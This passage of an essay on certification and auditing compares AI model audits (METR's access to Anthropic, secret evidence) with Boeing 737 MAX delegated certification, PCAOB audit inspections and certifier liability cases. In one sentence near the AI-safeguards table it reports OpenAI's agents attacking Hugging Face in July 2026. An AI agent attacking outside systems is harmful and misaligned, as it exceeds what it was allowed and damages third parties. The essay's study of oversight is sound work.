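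Technical methods could go further. One is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip where an auditor can run a test without seeing the model and without the developer seeing the test. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. It still takes too much computing power to be practical at the scale of leading models.

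These measures mostly protect secrets from the auditor, or from anyone who might steal them from the auditor, but publishing an audit can also reveal secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up, so readers had to trust METR's judgment of evidence they could not see.

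The terms of METR's November review partly addressed the problem of secret evidence. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on what was removed. Readers can then give less weight to conclusions based on secret evidence, which are harder to check even if the secrecy is justified.

Developers also control whether the access continues. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access". Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

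The last point is the strongest. Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can end the supervision. If it withdrew METR's access publicly, outsiders would at least know that something had changed. They would learn much less if Anthropic quietly answered fewer of METR's questions.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst about whatever a company withholds without a good reason, as financial auditors sometimes do. The developer of the summarising model would then have to either show an auditor how the model handles long records or sell the hospital a product whose certificate reads "long records: not assessed, access refused".

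## When the manufacturer's staff certify for the regulator: aviation

Outside auditors rarely see as much of a company as its own engineers do, so a regulator could ask those engineers to do the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this when it lets some Boeing employees decide on its behalf whether parts of a Boeing aircraft meet the safety rules. Delegated certification gives the checkers excellent access, but it makes the conflict of interest worse because they work for the company that wants the certificate.

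US airline flying became extremely safe while the FAA delegated much of its certification work. The same system also approved a dangerous design, the Boeing 737 MAX. In 2018 and 2019, two nearly new MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

### Three certificates for one aircraft

The FAA uses three main certificates for a new airliner:

- A type certificate approves the design.
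- A production certificate approves the manufacturer's system for building copies of that design.
- An airworthiness certificate states that one particular aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

The type certificate takes the most work, typically about five years for a major aircraft:

1. The manufacturer applies, and agrees with the FAA which regulations the design must meet.
2. The manufacturer writes certification plans, which explain how it will show that it meets them.
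3. Engineers carry out the analyses, ground tests and flight tests in the plans.
4. For each requirement, an authorised person reviews the evidence and makes a finding of compliance.
5. The FAA issues the certificate when the findings are complete.

Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the authorised person can be an employee of the manufacturer. The company chooses and pays these employees, but they are supposed to act for the FAA, whose rules forbid colleagues to put undue pressure on them. Authorised employees can also issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft.

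A manufacturer that changes an old design can ask the FAA to amend the existing type certificate. The 737's certificate dates from 1967, and the FAA amended it for the first MAX in March 2017. Boeing had to show that the changed parts, and the parts they affected, met the applicable rules, but it didn't have to reassess the rest. The Joint Authorities Technical Review brought together experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for changed designs, but that the process didn't adequately address the combined effect of many changes.

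### Why the FAA delegates, and how much

Most aviation regulators delegate some certification work. The people who build a new flight-control computer have much of the expertise in it, and delegation lets a regulator use that expertise without hiring them. Regulators also delegate to save money. In March 2019 Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

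The argument from expertise is stronger. A government can find more money, but engineers who leave Boeing for the FAA will gradually lose touch with the newest designs.

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's ODA unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and some had little experience. The office also had to make the findings that the FAA had not delegated, and it had two technical staff for each family of Boeing aircraft.

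The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and handed over more as the project went on. The later transfers included safety documents for the software that contributed to both crashes. The reviewers wrote that the extent of delegation doesn't compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved. They believed that more FAA involvement in this case would probably have led to a safer design.

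### What MCAS did

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots.

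MCAS activated based on readings from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Suppose each sensor gives badly wrong readings on one flight in 100,000, and the failures are unrelated. Software that compares the two sensors and switches itself off when they disagree would act on wrong readings only if both sensors failed in the same way on the same flight, which would happen at most once in 10 billion flights.

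In 2015, a Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing kept the design. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report in harsh language, but it quotes many of Boeing's own documents.

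MCAS also became more powerful during development. Boeing had designed it for sharp turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft behaved unacceptably when close to stalling at low speed, so in March 2016 managers approved a version that could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in a single activation, up from 0.6. Boeing didn't update its main safety assessment because it regarded high speed as the critical case. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the later versions of the software.

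### Four seconds to react

Aviation engineers rate possible failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a worse rating brings stricter requirements. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in September 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in ordinary flight as major.

Boeing rated the failure as hazardous under more extreme flying conditions, so its probability had to be no more than one in 10 million. The safety analysis multiplied the chance of a failure by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, so the failure itself could be as likely as one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this was not a standard way to show compliance.

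Both ratings depended on pilots correcting the problem quickly. FAA guidance for flight tests often allowed one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing thought pilots could easily handle. Boeing also assumed pilots would undo each movement before the next, so repeated activations would be no worse than one.

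The reviewers found no studies to support the four-second figure and traced the three-second reaction time to guidance from 1968. A test pilot waiting for a particular fault will respond faster than an airline pilot on a routine flight. A NASA study of working airline pilots found much longer delays, even when the pilots expected something to go wrong.

In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS, and described the result as "catastrophic". In that time, the later version of MCAS would have moved the stabiliser by its full 2.5 degrees.

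The House committee found this result in at least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018, but found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots. At least four Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the result and didn't report it. The rules did not require Boeing to disclose it.

### How the information became scattered

Courthouse News, citing a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, reports that FAA flight testers heard about the changes to MCAS but the engineers responsible for certification did not. Boeing also failed to submit certification documents describing the increase in MCAS's power, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

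The documents Boeing did submit described MCAS in fragments, partly because many were revisions of paperwork for the previous 737. An FAA engineer would have had to combine several documents to understand the whole system. The FAA concentrated on parts of the aircraft it considered riskier, such as the engines and landing gear.

Some of the confusion was deliberate. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the staff authorised to certify for the regulator agreed to the plan.

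Training mattered to Boeing because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made pilots of the previous 737 train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so this requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million.

On the day in March 2016 when its managers approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions. Many pilots therefore flew the MAX without knowing that MCAS existed.

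### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had needed to cut the power.

The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. The House committee, citing Indonesia's final accident report, says MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring it back up. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

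On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. According to Ethiopia's interim accident report, one of the plane's sensors had started giving false readings and MCAS had activated four times.

The certificate was supposed to cover the aircraft as ordinary airlines maintain it and ordinary crews fly it. Indonesia's investigators identified maintenance errors and poor coordination between the pilots as contributing factors, and Boeing's defenders point out that pilots could stop MCAS, as the crew on the first Lion Air flight did. But that crew had an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. If safety depended on him, the design had a serious fault.

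### A dangerous aircraft that followed the process

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA had seriously misunderstood MCAS, and it did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. By that account, the type certificate was a false pass in the sense that the design met the standard but was unsafe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was less sure that the design had met every rule. For example, its members couldn't work out how Boeing had shown compliance with part of the autopilot regulation.

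Another fault produced a simpler kind of false pass, in which aircraft had airworthiness certificates but didn't match the design that the certificates referred to. The approved design included a cockpit alert to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed. On more than 80% of MAX aircraft, it didn't work. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, and one of its authorised staff consented to the delay. By the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The FAA later confirmed that its safety regulations didn't require the alert, but that the alert had to work because it was part of the approved design.

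### Pressure on authorised staff

In November 2016, at the height of the MAX certification work, Boeing surveyed its authorised staff. Of those who replied, 39% reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee obtained the results from a whistleblower.

The survey measures perceptions and can't show that pressure changed any particular finding. It also leaves out anyone too worried to reply. But the FAA also found undue pressure when it interviewed authorised staff. Boeing's procedures made matters worse by requiring staff to try to solve problems within the company before they approached the FAA. Staff who spoke to the FAA directly could discuss only narrow technical questions and had to give Boeing a summary of the conversation.

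Returning the work to government employees would not remove all of this pressure. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2020, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, but 49% doubted that the agency itself would deal with safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason colleagues didn't report problems. The House committee also describes FAA managers who overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing, in one case over lightning protection on the 787.

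Pressure may have continued after the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. A faulty assumption about that reaction time had contributed to the crashes. The FAA replied that a number of the committee's allegations were unsubstantiated.

### What Congress changed in 2020

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. The FAA (2022) review of the changes lists three of the safety issues as MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated activations and how much control it had over the stabiliser. The new software compares readings from both sensors and activates MCAS only once each time they show a high angle.

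A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which closed several of the gaps in the MAX's certification:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilots.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates findings on critical design features.
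- The FAA must approve the individuals who act for it inside large aircraft manufacturers.
- Authorised staff may talk directly to the FAA, and supervisors who interfere with their work can face fines.

The Act also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings. The MAX had received an exception from this requirement, partly because Boeing argued that adding the system would be too expensive. When two more versions of the MAX were about to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements.

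The Act created a panel of outside experts to review safety culture at manufacturers with ODA units. The panel's February 2024 report found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made interference less likely, but that managers could still retaliate against authorised staff through pay and through the rankings that decide who loses a job first. It also found a gap between what senior managers thought about safety culture and what other employees experienced.

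### The door plug

Seven weeks before the panel reported, a door plug, which covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair, then put it back without the four bolts that should have held it in place and without the required record. It blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight, and named the FAA's ineffective supervision of the factory as a contributing cause.

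The FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019. This aircraft left the factory in late 2023, so government inspectors, not Boeing's staff, had approved it. Its certificate was another simple false pass, because the aircraft did not match the approved design. The bolts were missing behind a wall panel, so a final inspection was unlikely to reveal the problem, whether the FAA or Boeing carried it out.

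To catch the fault, someone had to check the bolts before a worker covered them, or notice that the repair record was missing. After the accident, the FAA put more inspectors in the factory and limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month.

### How Boeing regained its authority

The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. In September 2025 it began to return both powers, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. According to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026), the FAA restored them in full in July 2026 after finding that the two sets of inspectors reached similar results. This decision concerned finished aircraft; Boeing's staff had continued to make findings about designs throughout.

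Alternating weeks was a sensible test because it compared Boeing's inspectors with independent ones on similar aircraft. It was weaker than the back-checks in Gujarat, where a second team measured the same plants again. Boeing's staff also knew the FAA was watching them. A trial of this length can compare how often inspectors find common faults, but it provides little evidence about rare ones. Suppose one aircraft in 1,000 has a dangerous hidden fault, and each side inspects 200. There is an 82% chance that none of the aircraft Boeing's inspectors receive has the fault, in which case the trial wouldn't test their ability to find it.

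The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production, which would be a good response to the door-plug accident. By the summer of 2026, it had raised the limit on MAX production to 47 a month. In October it certified the 737-10, the largest MAX (Holloway, 2026, *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries*).

The Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations in 2021 for fixing the certification process, and in mid-2026 it still listed two as open. One is for the FAA to update the rule for changed designs, under which Boeing certified the MAX.

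### Low accident rates and delegation

Despite these failures, the system's overall safety record is excellent. In the five years before the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in 2019, airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. US airlines had lost one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. That US record ended in January 2025, when a military helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people, but the collision did not result from a certification failure like that of the MAX.

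Delegation clearly didn't prevent flying from becoming safe. It is much harder to show that delegation helped, because pilot training, engines, air traffic control and warning systems all improved too. Aviation also has several safeguards that continue to work after the FAA has issued a certificate:

- **Independent investigation.** The NTSB does not certify aircraft, so it has no earlier approval to defend. It can examine wreckage, flight recorders and company records, and it publishes its conclusions.
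- **Mandatory reporting.** Airlines must notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents immediately. Manufacturers must report certain failures and defects to the FAA, usually within 24 hours of confirming them. Pilots can also report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA.
- **Orders to fix aircraft in service.** The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which makes it illegal to fly an aircraft until its owner has made a repair or changed a procedure.
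- **Foreign regulators.** Other countries can ban an aircraft from their airspace even if the FAA thinks it is safe.

Cases where a certificate was wrong can show whether certificates or these safeguards did more to prevent harm. During certification of the 787, Boeing estimated that the aircraft's batteries would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries failed within ten days, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. The estimate was badly wrong, but the safeguards limited the damage. Regulators grounded the aircraft, Boeing redesigned the battery installation, and nobody died.

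The safeguards for aircraft already in service worked less well for the MAX. A Lion Air crew left its log entry incomplete, so the next crew, whose flight crashed, lacked vital information. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add a procedure to the flight manual, but the order did not mention MCAS, the flight-control software. In December 2018 an internal FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if MCAS was not fixed. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a fix, and the Ethiopian crash followed three months later. China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

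Even so, the safeguards probably saved many lives. Fifteen more crashes with the average death toll of the first two would have killed about 2,600 people.

Investigation was especially valuable because counting crashes would have been too slow. If the MAX had made 250,000 flights before its first crash, an aircraft with a normal record of one fatal crash per 2.5 million flights would have about a 10% chance of at least one crash in as many flights, so a single crash would be weak evidence about the design. But investigators could read the flight recorders and see what had moved the stabiliser.

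None of this shows that the certificates were useless. Certification also makes manufacturers fix problems before an aircraft enters service, and the accidents this prevents never appear in the statistics. On the MAX, Boeing strengthened MCAS because the aircraft would otherwise have failed the FAA's stall requirements, though the change created a new danger. Most plausibly, certification removes many faults, and the other safeguards stop most of those it misses from causing a long series of crashes. Aviation's low accident rate is therefore weak evidence that delegated certification would work in an industry without those safeguards.

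### Which of these safeguards AI has

AI has parts of this system, but most are newer or weaker:

| Safeguard | In aviation | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent investigation | A permanent agency with legal powers | Mostly by the developer or by outsiders it invites |
| Mandatory reporting | Covers manufacturers and airlines | California and the EU require large developers to report some serious incidents |
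| Orders to fix products in use | Routine in the US and elsewhere | The EU can require changes to general-purpose models or their withdrawal; the US has no equivalent of the FAA |
| Foreign regulators | Can ground an aircraft | Can block a service, as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023 under privacy law |

The largest gap between AI and aviation is in independent investigation. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation and on terms OpenAI had agreed to. After an air crash, the manufacturer takes part in the investigation, but it can't choose the investigators or delete their findings.

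Reporting rules also depend on somebody noticing the failure. An air crash is obvious, but an AI-written summary that leaves out an allergy may harm a patient without anyone tracing the harm to the model. The hospital might record it as a doctor's mistake, and a rule that covers only catastrophes would not require a report. Aviation collects reports of faults and near misses for this reason, and an AI scheme could ask hospitals to report omissions that a clinician caught in time.

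Repairs can be much faster in AI than in aviation. Boeing needed 20 months to get the MAX flying again, while a developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every hospital within hours. The developer can also spread a fault just as quickly. Airlines had fewer than 400 MAX aircraft when regulators grounded them, almost two years after the first one entered service, whereas a faulty update could reach thousands of hospitals in a day. If people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer may be unable to recall it.

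AI developers' safety staff have much in common with Boeing's authorised staff. They run many of the tests that outsiders rely on, and their employer wants to release the product. But no regulator approves them, makes the most important findings itself or protects their right to report problems directly to it. The disclosure rule that Congress adopted after the MAX crashes would be fairly easy to copy. Under such a rule, if a developer's own tests showed that the summarising model dropped allergies from long records, the developer would have to tell the certifier, even if the standard required tests only on short ones.

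## What keeps certifiers careful: supervision, liability and insurance

A developer's warning about missing allergies doesn't help if the certifier ignores it to keep the client. Three outside pressures can make a certifier more careful. A supervisor may inspect its work, a court may make it pay for the harm that follows a bad certificate, and an insurer that pays for accidents may insist on proper checks.

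### What accreditation checks

Accreditation is the usual form of supervision. The accreditation body reads a sample of the certifier's files, checks its impartiality rules and its auditors' qualifications, and watches some of the auditors at work. The United States has several accreditation bodies, but EU law allows each country only one national body, which makes it harder for certifiers to choose a lenient one.

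These checks can catch a certifier that sends untrained staff or signs off audits with half the tests missing. They are much worse at catching false evidence. Suppose a certifier issued 200 certificates, and the auditor invented the test results for 20 of them. An accreditor who reads ten of the files may find nothing wrong, because an invented result looks the same on paper as a real one. If the accreditor instead repeated the tests behind ten certificates chosen at random, it would have about a two-in-three chance of picking at least one with invented results. Repeat tests like these, called back-checks, were part of the reforms that stopped most of the false reports in Gujarat.

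Watching auditors at work has the same weakness as an announced factory visit, since an auditor who knows the accreditor is present will do the job properly that day. The certifier also pays the accreditor, which gives the accreditor the same conflict of interest that the certifier has with its own clients. SAAS was supervising the certifiers for SA8000, the labour standard, when one of them, RINA, certified the Karachi factory that burned down three weeks later.

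### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Until then, American audit firms had mostly reviewed one another. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. A compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers pays for this, so an audit firm can't switch to a more lenient inspector.

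PCAOB inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. They don't usually recount the stock in the client's warehouse. Their inspections are therefore more thorough than an ordinary file review, but they aren't full back-checks.

The effect of the inspections is hard to measure because the board is supposed to inspect every auditor, which leaves no comparison group. Many foreign companies list their shares in the United States, but some foreign governments refused to let the board inspect auditors in their countries. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared those auditors with foreign auditors whom the board could inspect.

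Auditors who could be inspected were stricter than those who couldn't. They gave more going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive, and reported more material weaknesses, which are serious faults in a company's financial controls. Their clients also did less earnings management, which means using accounting choices to make profits look better or smoother. The two groups of auditors showed no observable difference before inspections began. The pattern held whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

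An auditor can issue more warnings without becoming more accurate, by warning healthy companies too. The drop in earnings management is harder to explain that way. Governments that kept the inspectors out may also have differed from the others in ways that affected auditing later, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Since nobody redid the audits, the study can't show how many bad accounts auditors still approved.

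Other studies use different methods and mostly agree. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) examined companies across 55 countries. These companies were not listed in the United States but used auditors registered with the board. The board had no mandate over their audits, yet the audits improved after it first inspected the auditor, and by more than they had under the threat of inspection alone. Audit firms seem to have changed how they worked in general, not only on the audits the board might inspect.

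Investors also responded to the inspections. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, made use of the different times at which inspections began to affect companies, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year. Once inspections had started, share prices responded more strongly to unexpected profits or losses, which is consistent with investors trusting the figures more. But greater trust is good only if the audits have improved enough to deserve it. Without the studies of audit quality, the same result could be a sign of false assurance.

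*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) concludes that inspections improved audits of companies' internal controls by making audit firms fix faults in their procedures. The paper also gives two reasons why inspections might not have had this effect. The PCAOB doesn't choose audits at random, so the faults it finds may be unusual ones, and fixing them may do little for the rest of a firm's work. Firms may also resist expensive fixes, because higher fees and more adverse opinions make clients more likely to dismiss their auditor. Inspected firms still depended on their clients for money, but they also had reason to fear the inspectors.

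Inspections also work less well when a firm knows in advance which audits will be inspected, even if they were chosen at random. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, paid a $50 million penalty after staff used leaked lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and revised working papers for audits they had already finished.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which already oversees it. The Senate removed that provision before the bill became law. Inspections might have continued under the commission, but a supervisor that Congress might abolish is in a weaker position to antagonize large firms.

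### An auditor of AI auditors

A similar board for AI would need a legal right to see the auditors' files. AI auditors usually work under confidentiality agreements, which a developer could otherwise use to keep the board out, much as foreign governments kept out the PCAOB. The board would also need a penalty that certifiers fear, such as suspension, which California's legislation allows.

It could then repeat part of the work with little effort, which is difficult in accounting. Inspectors can't rerun last year's stock count, but they can give the same version of the record-summarising model the same 150 records, if the developer has kept that version. They could also add records that the first auditor never tried, to look for dangers the original test missed.

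The board could also publish how many of each certifier's approved products later fall short. Suppose two certifiers have each certified that 100 products make a serious error in no more than one summary in 1,000. Hospitals later check random samples of real summaries and find that 4 of the first certifier's products and 30 of the second's exceed that limit. Publishing those two numbers would help a purchasing manager more than a statement that both certifiers are accredited, and it would reward certifiers for being strict. The board would need to adjust the numbers for the products each certifier takes on, or certifiers would avoid the difficult ones.

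Few AI certifiers could build up such a record quickly. A firm that audits three frontier models a year might go a decade without a catastrophe even if its work were poor, so for rare dangers the board would have to judge the firm's methods. Lamoreaux's results are encouraging because they concern auditors whom the board could inspect, and a small board can keep the threat of inspection credible with a modest number of inspections. It would still need inspectors who understand the models at least as well as the auditors do.

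### Breast implants and the certifier who saw no evidence

A supervisor can act before anyone is hurt, whereas liability keeps certifiers careful by making them fear what a court will do afterwards. Two cases involving German certifiers show how uncertain that deterrent can be.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants around the world. EU law required a notified body, a private certifier with official approval, to check the quality systems of companies that make such devices. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, which visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. PIP's founder later went to prison for fraud.

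PIP had gone bankrupt and patients couldn't recover much from it, so some sought compensation from its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, brought the case that reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. The check is simple, because the amount of silicone a factory buys can be compared with the amount its implants require. A factory that puts 300 grams of gel into each of 100,000 implants needs 30 tonnes, so records showing that it had bought only 10 tonnes of the approved silicone would suggest that it was using something else.

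TÜV Rheinland argued in its defence that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to assess a quality system, not to test implants. That is a fair description of management-system certification, which is also the kind AI developers hold under ISO/IEC 42001.

In February 2017 the CJEU ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through the manufacturer's business records, but had to act if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. According to the law firm Bristows, the court left notified bodies some discretion over how they work, as long as they showed all due diligence. The court also accepted that the role of notified bodies is to protect patients, but left it to each country's law to decide when a patient can claim damages.

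Under the ruling, a certifier must investigate once it has evidence of a problem, but a scheduled visit and a review of the quality manual are unlikely to uncover any. A certifier that looks less hard may therefore have fewer duties. The requirement of due diligence limits this, but it is vague enough for judges to disagree about what certifiers must do.

German and French courts reached different conclusions about the same certifier's visits to the same factory. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In France, an appeals court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, the country's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, and in 2021 appeals courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris both found the company negligent. Certifiers could have learned little from these cases about how much care the law required until more than ten years after the fraud came to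 light.

Lawmakers dealt with the inspections more directly. Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability* notes that the European Commission had already responded to the scandal with a recommendation in 2013. The Commission observed that notified bodies interpreted the existing rules differently, and it set benchmarks for their assessments, including unannounced audits. The recommendation wasn't binding, but the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices is. It requires certifiers to visit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and to test a sample of the products or of what is on the production line.

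Surprise visits would have made PIP's fraud much riskier, because staff could not have cleared away the industrial silicone beforehand. But with only one surprise visit every five years, a fraud that lasted eight years might face just one, and whether inspectors detected it would depend on what they chose to sample.

### The dam at Brumadinho

TÜV Rheinland could say that its client had deceived it, but staff at TÜV SÜD, a separate company based in Munich, allegedly knew about the danger.

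On 25 January 2019 a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil, killing at least 270 people. The mine belonged to the Brazilian company Vale, and a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD had certified the dam's stability in September 2018 (Schebitz 2026, *Dammbruch Brumadinho*).

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)* sets out the case against the certifier. TÜV SÜD's subsidiary reported problems with the dam's drainage in March 2018, and Vale largely ignored its recommendations. The certifier's employees then found that the dam fell short of the required stability factor, which compares its strength with the forces acting on it. They allegedly switched to a new, faulty calculation method and used the result to declare the dam safe.

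TÜV SÜD said it was convinced that it had "no legal responsibility" for the failure, and that it believed its Brazilian division and Vale had complied with the laws and standards of the time (Insurance Journal, *TÜV SÜD Hit by ‘Significant Damages’ Claim in Germany*, 2021).

If the claimants are right, the certificate was a false pass that somebody issued knowingly. If TÜV SÜD is right, the dam met the legal standard and still collapsed four months later, so the standard was too weak. Either way, the certificate did not protect the people living below the dam, although the second explanation would be better for the company in court.

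In the civil case, about 1,500 relatives, survivors and affected communities are asking a regional court in Munich for more than €600 million. Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), a statement by the claimants' lawyers, explains that the court follows German procedure but must apply Brazilian law on liability. To establish causation, the claimants argue that without a certificate, the authorities would have evacuated communities and people would not have gone into the mine.

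The court began hearing engineers as witnesses on 2 December 2026. According to Knauth (2026), in *Unfall*, the first, from Brazil, testified that a German engineer had been seen as a kind of superior. The claimants' lawyer says that Brazilian staff presented their doubts to the German engineer and that the decision to certify followed immediately. The German engineer's role matters because the claimants are suing the German parent company, which held its stake in the Brazilian firm only indirectly. A further hearing is due on 10 December.

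The criminal cases are also slow. In early 2023 a Brazilian federal court accepted charges against Vale, the TÜV SÜD subsidiary and 16 executives, including 270 counts of aggravated homicide (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *TÜV SÜD & Vale criminal lawsuit*). Hearings started on 23 February 2026 and should continue into 2027 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Brazil*, 2026). In June, three TÜV SÜD engineers and one from Vale asked Brazil's Superior Court of Justice to throw out the prosecution (Costa, *Brumadinho*, 2026). The same judges had reopened the case against Vale's former president that month.

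Prosecutors in Munich have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide. ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* criticizes them for still not deciding whether to bring charges, and warns that the time limit expires in January 2029. ECCHR isn't neutral, since it supported the criminal complaint, but the dates alone show how long the case has taken. In May the prosecutors said they expected to finish by early 2027.

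### How much liability is enough

A large potential claim can deter a certifier from signing even if the chance of paying it is small. Suppose a dam has a one-in-500 chance of collapsing, a collapse would lead to €600 million in damages, and a court would hold the certifier liable half of the time. Signing the certificate then has an expected cost of €600,000, which few inspection fees would cover.

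But if the victims can sue only a local subsidiary with €5 million, the expected cost falls to €5,000, and the fee may easily exceed that. A long delay weakens the threat of liability further, since the manager who approved the certificate may have retired before the court decides. The Munich court's view of the parent company's responsibility could therefore affect how other international certifiers supervise distant offices.

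Certifiers object that heavy liability punishes good firms along with bad ones. A careful certifier that only accepts dams with a one-in-5,000 chance of collapse still faces an expected cost of €60,000 per dam, if courts are as likely to blame it after a disaster as they are to blame a careless one. It must add that to its fee or leave the business. A firm with few assets has less to lose and can charge less, so the certifiers that remain might be those least able to pay victims. The European Commission had a similar worry in 2008, when it recommended that EU countries limit the civil liability of financial auditors. Only four very large audit firms remained after Arthur Andersen's collapse, and losing another would have left big companies with little choice of auditor.

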